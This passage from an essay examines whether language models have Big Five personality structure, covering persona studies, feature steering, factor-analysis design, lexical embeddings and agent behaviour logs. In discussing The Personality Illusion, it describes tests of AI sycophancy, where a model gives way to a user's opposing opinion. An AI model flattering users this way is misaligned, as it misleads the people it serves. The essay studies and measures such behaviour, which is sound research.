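The table for GPT-4o-mini has the shape that P-technique requires, with occasions in rows and measures in columns. Across the six events, extraversion correlates with conscientiousness at above 0.99, with agreeableness at 0.97 and with neuroticism at −0.98. Six rows are far too few for a factor analysis, but these correlations would give one dominant factor of misfortune, with divorce and unemployment at one end and the four other events at the other. All four traits would load on this factor, although they are separate dimensions across people.

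This single factor depends on which events Yu and colleagues chose. Without the two unhappy events, the changes in extraversion all lie between 0.50 and 0.71, which leaves little variation to correlate. If they had compared noisy parties with quiet libraries, and relaxed weekends with strict deadlines, extraversion and conscientiousness might have varied independently.

A model has no everyday life to sample from, as a person does, so the researcher has to choose the situations. The most serious objection to studying a model as a single case is that this choice affects its correlations and factors as well as its average scores.

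The closest equivalent to an ordinary week is a random sample of the requests people send. That sample would still describe the model only among particular users, since a programming assistant and a companionship app can run on the same weights and receive almost no requests in common. Single-case studies still have value despite this objection, but the factors they find describe the model only in a stated population of situations. Ann's comparative score likewise depends on a stated population of people.

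### Do models respond to context at all?

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* found that language models are "state-blind", which looks like the opposite result. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B each answered 127 questions: 77 about political and social opinions and 50 dilemmas, such as whether to keep a wallet full of cash. Each model answered every question without a profile and with each of six psychological profiles, including one that was anxious and in need of reassurance and another that was driven and assertive.

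Adding any profile changed the answers by about 20% on average, but the differences between profiles fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The average similarity in meaning between replies to the same question under different profiles ranged from 0.77 for Llama to 0.85 for Qwen, where 1 means identical. The paper concludes that models respond to a persona but don't capture the changes of state that context produces in a person.

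The design does not quite test this. The profiles came from posts that Reddit users wrote in different forums, and the paper treats them as the changing states of users. But the model was told that it was a person with these characteristics, so each profile swapped one character for another. A test of how the model responds to context would keep the character fixed and change the circumstances. Replies to the same question about a wallet also share a topic, so they are similar in meaning whoever gives them.

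The two experiments measured different things, so their results are compatible. GPT-4o-mini changed its self-ratings a great deal when told that its circumstances might affect it. It is still unclear whether a model's ordinary replies change as much with its circumstances, and the gap Contreras found between self-description and behaviour is a reason not to assume they do.

### Changing the model from the inside

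Correlations across situations can't show what inside the model links one answer to another, because a change of situation changes all the text the model reads about its circumstances. An intervention can show this, because the researcher keeps the situation the same and changes one internal quantity. Testing the causal reading of Ann's extraversion would take the same kind of evidence, but psychologists can't set her extraversion to a chosen level.

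As a model reads and writes, it represents each word fragment as a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list. The usual way to find a direction for a trait is to average the activations over texts that express it and subtract the average over texts that express its opposite. The researcher then adds a multiple of the direction to the activations h while the model writes:

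h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets its strength and sign. Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are directions of this kind, intended for monitoring and controlling a model's character traits.

#### Five features for five traits

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, applied the idea to a single model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active directions out of many thousands, called features.

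For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences describing different reactions to the same situation. In one pair, a boss is counting on a project by the end of the day, and the speaker either organises the work carefully or puts it off. They looked for features active for many more sentences of one kind than the other, then steered the model with each candidate while it answered questions about how it would behave. They kept one feature per trait and tested it on a separate benchmark, in which users describe realistic situations and the model chooses what to advise. The table shows the share of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of someone high in the trait.

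| Trait | Feature pushed down | No intervention | Feature pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.628 | 0.705 | 0.785 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.829 | 0.870 | 0.904 |
| Extraversion | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.661 |
| Neuroticism | 0.102 | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| Openness | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.544 |

Every trait moved in the intended direction, and at least 94% of the answers remained valid. The weights and situations were the same in all three columns, so the feature caused any differences too large to be chance. The effect is clear for extraversion and neuroticism, but the gap between the two ends for openness is under 0.03 and could be chance, since the table gives no margin of error.

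Directions found by simple averaging did worse on some traits. For neuroticism, the direction raised the score to 0.93 but left only 14% of answers valid. For extraversion and conscientiousness, pushing the model either way along the direction lowered the score. But for agreeableness, averaging moved the model further than the feature did, and almost all answers were still valid.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the features on a social skills benchmark. Increasing agreeableness improved anger management and ethical competence but worsened performance on several tasks that require initiative. They note that these trade-offs match findings about people. However, some matches were likely even by chance, given the many skills, two directions and large literature to compare against.

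#### What the names assume

These experiments show that a model has internal features that can be adjusted to change its trait-like behaviour. They do not show that the Big Five organise that behaviour, because Zhang and colleagues searched for Big Five contrasts and labelled what they found accordingly. A search for the contrast between a pirate's speech and an accountant's might well find a pirate feature, but that would not show that talking like a pirate is a basic dimension of the model's behaviour.

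The selection of features was also lenient. Each trait has six narrower facets, such as warmth and assertiveness for extraversion, and a feature qualified if it visibly changed the answer to one question out of six, so the feature called extraversion could be mostly liveliness. In a check on the screening, a panel of psychologists agreed with only 103 of the 286 features that a language model had accepted from 723 candidates, although in the main procedure people also reviewed the candidates.

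The feature for conscientiousness is active mainly on full stops, but it more likely responds to the meaning of the preceding sentence than to the punctuation. Both sentences in every pair end with a full stop, yet the feature was active in 347 of the conscientious sentences and only 31 of the others. This pattern held after rewording.

The benchmark scores cover only the pairing of each feature with its own trait. A test of the Big Five would also need the other twenty pairings. If the feature that raises neuroticism also lowered extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness, it might represent general distress, the same dimension that divorce and unemployment produced in GPT-4o-mini.

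If steering an extraversion feature changes a model's extraversion scores, that doesn't show that the feature causes the ordinary variation in those scores across situations. The model might be livelier with a party planner than with a tax lawyer for reasons that hardly involve the feature. To check, a researcher could record the feature's activity across many situations without steering and see whether scores on the extraversion items rise and fall with it.

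### When two single cases share an attribute

P-technique might give a factor that looks like extraversion in one model and a similar factor in another. Borsboom and Dolan asked when two such factors represent the same attribute. They were replying to John Nesselroade and colleagues, who had proposed letting the loadings differ from person to person as long as the correlations among the factors were the same for everyone.

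Borsboom and Dolan reject equal correlations as a criterion for whether a measure captures the same attribute in different people. Adults lose height as they age, so over the years height and weight correlate positively in people who steadily lose weight, negatively in people who steadily gain it, and not at all in people whose weight fluctuates around a steady level. A tape measure still measures height in all of them. They add that if alcohol makes one man more sociable and another less sociable, a correct measure of sociability should correlate positively with drinking in the first man and negatively in the second.

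Their own criterion is measurement invariance across individuals, which requires equal loadings, intercepts and variances of ε. Extraversion and agreeableness may still be the same factors in two models even if they rise together in one and move in opposite directions in the other. But if "I am talkative" has a loading of 0.8 on extraversion in one model and 0.1 in the other, the shared name is little evidence that the factor is the same. The variance of ε depends partly on a language model's temperature setting, so a researcher who runs two models at different temperatures could find a violation caused only by that difference.

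A change within one individual may not be comparable with a difference between individuals. Borsboom and Dolan imagine that Hank's score rises by 10 points between two occasions, and that he also scores 10 points higher than Jane on one occasion. The two gaps reflect the same attribute only if one measurement model covers both. That model has to include average levels, which Nesselroade and colleagues' method removes by analysing only each person's deviations from their own average. Similarly, if a language model's extraversion score rises by 10 points at an imaginary party, the rise is comparable with a 10-point gap between two language models only if the items work alike in both comparisons and the analysis keeps the averages.

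### A design for one model

No published experiment has factored one model's answers over a large sample of situations to test whether the resulting factors resemble the Big Five. The following design could do so.

A single-case study could use one model with public weights, so that nobody can update it during the study, and keep its system prompt fixed. It would draw 500 situations at random from real user requests. Zhang and colleagues instead selected situations in which a trait would show, keeping 50 of 100 categories for conscientiousness and 19 for openness. Selecting situations this way helps in a search for features, but it would bias a test of structure toward the Big Five.

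The researcher uses 60 items, twelve for each trait, half of them reverse-keyed, and rewords them to ask about the present ("Right now I feel like talking"). In each situation, the model first writes its reply to the user. The researcher asks one item, then returns to the point just after the reply to ask the next, so the model answers each item without seeing its other answers. This takes 30,000 questions. If the model's weights are public, the researcher can read off the probability of each answer option and calculate the exact average answer.

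With a commercial model, the researcher would have to estimate these averages by sampling. Suppose an item's average has a variance of 0.1 across situations, and single answers have a variance of 0.5 around it. The reliability of an average of R answers is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5/R)

which is 0.17 for one answer and 0.67 for ten. Ten answers per question would make 300,000 in all.

Response bias can also change between situations. Half the items are reverse-keyed, so the average of all 60 raw answers in a situation mostly reflects bias. The researcher can subtract that average from each answer before flipping the reverse-keyed items.

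The researcher then splits the situations into two halves of 250 and runs the factor analysis on the first. To choose the number of factors, they shuffle each item's column separately, which removes any real correlation between items, and keep only the factors that account for more variance than those from the shuffled data. With 250 rows, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.06, while two items that each load 0.6 on a factor correlate at 0.36, so a real factor of that strength would be easy to see. The researcher then uses Tucker's coefficient, with the item permutation test, to compare the loadings with those found in people, and uses the second half to check whether the factors recur in new situations.

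Three additions would make the result more informative. Raters who don't know the hypothesis could score the 500 replies for the same traits, which would show whether the self-ratings follow the behaviour. A second sample of requests, from a different kind of product, would show how far the factors depend on the situations. Researchers could also steer the model, a test psychologists can't run on a person. If a latent variable produces the answers, raising it by δ should move item j by λⱼδ, so an item with a loading of 0.8 should move twice as far as one with a loading of 0.4, and reverse-keyed items should move the other way.

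Five factors that match the human loadings, recur in the second half and pass the steering test would be strong evidence that this model varies along the Big Five in these situations. A single factor running from pleasant to unpleasant requests would mean that the five scores mostly repeat one another, as they seem to in GPT-4o-mini's life events. Several stable factors that group the items differently would mean that the variation has a structure but the Big Five names don't fit it. If no factor exceeds those in the shuffled data, the items don't move together across situations. The model might still have a strong disposition that is too constant to detect without comparing it with other models.

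## Knowledge about people or the model's own disposition

If a psychologist who knows the Big Five well filled in a questionnaire on behalf of 200 invented people, a factor analysis of her answers would probably give five clean factors. Those factors would reflect her knowledge of how people differ rather than her own personality. Language models have learned from a great deal of text about people, very likely including personality questionnaires and their scoring keys. When a model's answers show Big Five structure, as the answers of GPT-4o's personas partly did, the model may likewise be drawing on its knowledge of people. Alternatively, the five traits may organise the model's own conduct.

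### Trait structure in text

Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, looked for trait structure in a language model without giving it questionnaires. They used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that can fill in missing words and was trained on Wikipedia, books and web pages. They put 435 trait adjectives, one at a time, into a sentence about how close friends see the speaker's personality, with two blanks beside the adjective. The model represents what might fill the blanks as a list of 1,024 numbers, and two adjectives count as similar if their lists correlate. The resulting table has one column per adjective, like the tables behind the Big Five, but its rows are the 1,024 numbers instead of people.

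Cutler and Condon compared the factors with those from 899 sets of ratings in which people described themselves or someone they knew. Tucker's coefficient was 0.89 for the first factor and 0.79 for the second and third. By the usual rule of thumb, only the first is fairly similar to its human counterpart. But all three coefficients are well above chance. A long list of adjectives contains many opposites, so the loadings take both signs and chance alone would give coefficients near zero. Neuroticism and openness, the two smallest of the five factors in the human ratings, appeared only weakly and inconsistently.

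This structure comes from the way people write about one another. It can't describe DeBERTa's own conduct, because DeBERTa doesn't hold conversations or make decisions for anyone and so has no conduct to describe.

Chatbots can also estimate the structure when asked. Schoenegger and colleagues, in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, asked forecasters to estimate the correlation across people between the two items in each of 249 pairs from a personality inventory. The forecasters were lay people, academic experts, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and PersonalityMap, a network specialised for this task. According to the published reviews of the first version, the AI systems beat most individual humans. The median human estimates did about as well as PersonalityMap and at least as well as the two chatbots.

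GPT-4o and Claude matter more here than PersonalityMap because nobody built them to forecast correlations. A model that can estimate how "I am talkative" and "I am sociable" correlate across people has the knowledge to write answers for a thousand imaginary people with about the same correlation. One reviewer cautioned that correlations between self-ratings partly reflect habits of answering, so a good forecast may reproduce those habits as well as any effect of the traits.

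Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared people's impressions of fictional characters with the activations of one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The impressions came from a website where 3.4 million volunteers had rated the characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two scales correlate if characters who score high on one also tend to score high on the other. For each scale, they also found a direction in the model's activations by contrasting its answers as characters from the two ends. This gave two grids of correlations for the same 385 scales, one from people and one from the model.

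The two grids correlated at 0.77 across all 73,920 pairs of scales, and at 0.71 without the pairs that people treat as near-synonyms. Some of this agreement may come from the prompts. Each prompt named a character known for the trait, and Geng and colleagues used human ratings to choose five characters for each end of a scale. Only 877 characters filled the 3,850 places, so scales that go together in the ratings will often have shared characters. When the prompts gave the trait without naming a character, the correlation over a matched set of 220 scales fell from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still far above chance.

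The model's largest component ran from ignorant and vague to knowledgeable and precise, and accounted for 37% of the variance in the directions. The second ran from cold to warm and accounted for 22%, and no other reached 10%. These main dimensions differed from the Big Five and matched the two that psychologists had found in 1968 in people's judgements of which trait words go together.

Geng and colleagues also fed the model lines spoken by 256 characters who had not been used to find the directions. The model's activations along the directions agreed with human ratings of a typical character at 0.33. So the directions respond to the personality of whoever the text is about. When a model processes Michael Corleone's lines, its activations carry information about his ruthlessness, but the model does not become ruthless. Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these directions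 in its own conduct.

A negative result limits how much the text alone can explain. In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) tried to build traits without psychological theory from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. They sorted 2,818 trait adjectives into six clusters. The tightest, which included words such as "unlovable" and "incompetent", seemed to reflect the form of the words as much as any trait. When they used the clusters to describe a million Reddit comments, a single cluster of negative words accounted for over 83% of the adjectives in most communities, so it hardly distinguished one community from another. A list of 50 adjectives from Big Five scales did better. It showed, for example, that a forum on marriage used the most language related to neuroticism.

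Sorting 300 questionnaire items into five clusters produced four that matched Big Five traits and none that matched extraversion. The missing extraversion cluster is partly due to the method. Factor analysis can put "talkative" and "quiet" on one factor with opposite signs, but clustering has no signs and groups the two words only if their embeddings are close. The scores for fit to the items were also nearly equal, at 0.312 for the Big Five list and 0.308 for the six clusters.

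Even so, word meanings in text most reliably yield a contrast between good and bad qualities plus one or two further dimensions, not the full Big Five. If a chatbot's answers show all five factors clearly, it may have learned them from questionnaires and psychology articles, which already group the items by trait.

### What would separate the two readings

Factor analyses across personas can't show whether the factors reflect knowledge about people or the model's own disposition. A model with good knowledge of people would produce human-like factors even if the traits didn't shape its own behaviour. Three other tests could distinguish the two explanations.

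| Test | If the model draws on knowledge about people | If the five traits organise its own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to predict how items correlate across people, then compare its mistakes with the correlations among its self-ratings in different situations | The same mistakes turn up in the self-ratings | The self-ratings follow its conduct, even where that contradicts its predictions |
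| Record what it does in many situations without asking about personality | Its behaviours need not group into the five traits | Behaviours that belong to one trait rise and fall together |
| Compare its self-ratings with its conduct | The two need not agree | They agree at least roughly |

The first test would be easy to run, but nobody appears to have done so. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that tidy people are shy. If its ratings of its own tidiness and shyness rise together across situations, but the tidiness and shyness in its replies are unrelated, the ratings probably come from its beliefs about people.

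Both readings can be true. Training might lead a model to play one character by default, and its knowledge of how such a character behaves would shape what it does. Its self-ratings would then agree with its conduct, and its disposition would consist of applying that knowledge. Agreement therefore can't rule out the first reading. A lack of agreement is more informative, because it counts against the model having a disposition that the questionnaire measures.

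### From self-ratings to conduct

*The Personality Illusion* reports the most direct test of that agreement. The researchers first compared six small base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working toward goals. After tuning, self-ratings varied less from run to run and correlated more strongly with one another. Self-regulation rose with extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism. The researchers consider this pattern more human-like, but a tendency to give flattering answers would also produce it. The largest coefficient was for extraversion, and studies of people give mixed results on whether extraversion is related to self-regulation.

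They then gave 12 instruction-tuned models, from one with 1.5 billion parameters up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks that psychologists use to measure behaviour. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, and a bad card would cost points and end the game. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations, overconfidence, and whether the model's confidence in an answer stayed the same on review. Each model did every task 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

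The researchers used studies of people to list the expected direction of each trait's effect on each behaviour, such as extraversion increasing risk-taking. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, about what chance would give. The coefficient of agreeableness on sycophancy was 6.6 in the six large models and −10.5 in the six small ones.

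This result is less damning than it looks, because the analysis of single models could hardly have come out otherwise. For each model, the researchers related task results to self-ratings across runs, controlling for prompt and temperature. The model filled in the questionnaire and did the tasks in separate conversations, so the two sets of results could hardly covary, just as with questionnaire items asked separately. Even a model that was always extraverted and always reckless would have produced the same chance-level result.

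Agreement with the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o, both with intervals that included 50%. Only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above 50%. With 12 models, the chance that at least one passes a 5% threshold by luck is about 46%. Analyses that pool all the models could show whether models that describe themselves as agreeable give way more often, but they have only 12 cases for studying lasting differences between models.

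A second experiment avoids the problem because the researchers changed something that could affect both measurements. They gave the models a persona described with agreeable traits and tested how well the two measurements predicted whether the persona was present. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was present by about 50 (coefficient 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67). Even in the most favourable of the three prompting styles, the figure for sycophancy was only about 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the self-ratings but made no reliable difference to the card game.

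This result is expected if the model is drawing on learned knowledge about people. Given an agreeable persona, it can fill out a questionnaire as an agreeable person would without behaving differently on other tasks. But the experiment used only two tasks, and in other studies personas have affected more than questionnaire answers. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the posts a model wrote in character matched the characters' questionnaire scores. Steering a model's internal features also changed the advice it gave. Personas may have more effect on tasks that involve portraying someone than on tasks that require a single number or choice.

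### Traits from what agents do

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, started with behaviour and used questionnaires later. They collected 345,667 public records of AI agents doing tasks such as programming, research and customer service. An agent is a model running inside a harness, the software that lets it use tools and act step by step. They sampled 27,803 of these records and had another model label each step with behaviours such as planning, reasoning or executing. They then counted these labels and different kinds of words to get 318 features for each record.

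Zhao and colleagues then subtracted the average effect of each task and each harness. They kept the 79 features that were stable within a task, ranked models similarly across tasks, and differed enough between models. Factor analysis gave two factors for actions, which they called planful and deliberate, and four for language: talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

Zhao and colleagues averaged each feature over all of a model's records before the factor analysis, so a model with 300 records still supplies one row. The factors therefore describe differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores highest on planful because it states plans more often than other models and returns to planning more readily after other steps. The analysis can't show whether these habits rise and fall together across Sonnet's tasks, because averaging removed that information.

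A researcher could use the same data to factor-analyse one model's records and compare the loadings with those found across models. Each model has about 350 records on average. All 318 features of a record come from one run, so they can covary within a model, unlike answers to items asked in separate conversations. Even for the features that Zhao and colleagues kept, differences between models account for only 10% to 49% of the variance that remains after adjusting for task and harness, so at least half of it lies within models.

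Any such analysis would inherit measurement problems. Zhao and colleagues checked the labels against a human's on 56 steps and found chance-corrected agreement of 0.30 overall and only 0.22 for planning, where 1 would be perfect. Many of the features also overlap by definition, such as the share of planning steps and the share of planning early in a task, so a planning factor would partly reflect that overlap.

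The table of factor scores lists Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a date in its name and once without. If the two entries are the same model, their scores should match, but they differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors. They differ by three standard deviations on absolutist, the tendency to use words like "never" and "always". Absolutist also changed the most when Zhao and colleagues left out one kind of task at a time. The two action factors hardly changed in that test, with a Tucker's coefficient of at least 0.97 each time.

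Zhao and colleagues matched four of the factors to Big Five traits by content and compared the factor scores with the models' self-ratings on those traits. Self-rated extraversion correlated at 0.07 with the energetic factor, and conscientiousness at 0.12 with the planful factor. Agreeableness correlated at −0.20 with the responsible factor, which measures cooperative and polite wording, although the expected correlation was positive. None of these correlations is statistically significant, and the benchmark from research on people is about 0.30.

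The p-values imply a sample of about 65 models. At that size, a correlation of 0.07 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.31, so the extraversion result alone can't exclude a link as strong as the human one. But the human figure is for predicting behaviour in one specific situation from a trait score. Averages over hundreds of records should be easier to predict than single acts, so the models' shortfall is probably larger than the difference between the raw correlations. Response bias in the self-ratings would also weaken the correlations, so they may reflect the questionnaire more than whether models have lasting dispositions.

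### The argument from prediction

A score can be useful for prediction without measuring a trait, so someone who needs a profile for practical reasons does not have to settle the dispute about inner structure. Psychologists often defend the Big Five in this way. The defence is sound, and it would hold even if a model's answers came entirely from text about people. If a model learned from such text and also behaved as it described itself, its self-description would still predict its behaviour.

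The defence does need the predictions to succeed. Suppose we pick two models at random and bet that the one with the higher questionnaire score will also show more of the behaviour. If both measures follow normal distributions, a correlation of r makes the bet right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.30 that is 60%, and for the correlation of 0.07 between extraversion and energetic it is 52%. Contreras's questionnaire was written for language models, but its average is 0.09, so it would do no better.

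A questionnaire also has to be judged against direct observation of the model. Psychologists ask people about themselves partly because observing them for months is expensive, but a developer can run a model on a thousand sample tasks in an afternoon. For the features that Zhao and colleagues kept, a model's average on one kind of task correlated with its average on another at 0.30 to 0.73. These figures overstate how well the method works because the features were selected for this consistency, but no comparable selection has produced a self-rating that predicts behavior as well.

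Behavioural scores need a fair comparison too. Planfulness correlates with success on the tasks at 0.38, but it also correlates with release date at 0.42, so newer models may simply plan more and succeed more. In a convincing test, researchers would name the behaviour in advance and make predictions for models not used to build the scale, and those predictions would beat a forecast based on release date alone.

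Even a score that passed its test would support only the kind of prediction that was tested. For example, a score that correctly picks the more careful of two models might not predict whether that model becomes careless when a user is in a hurry.
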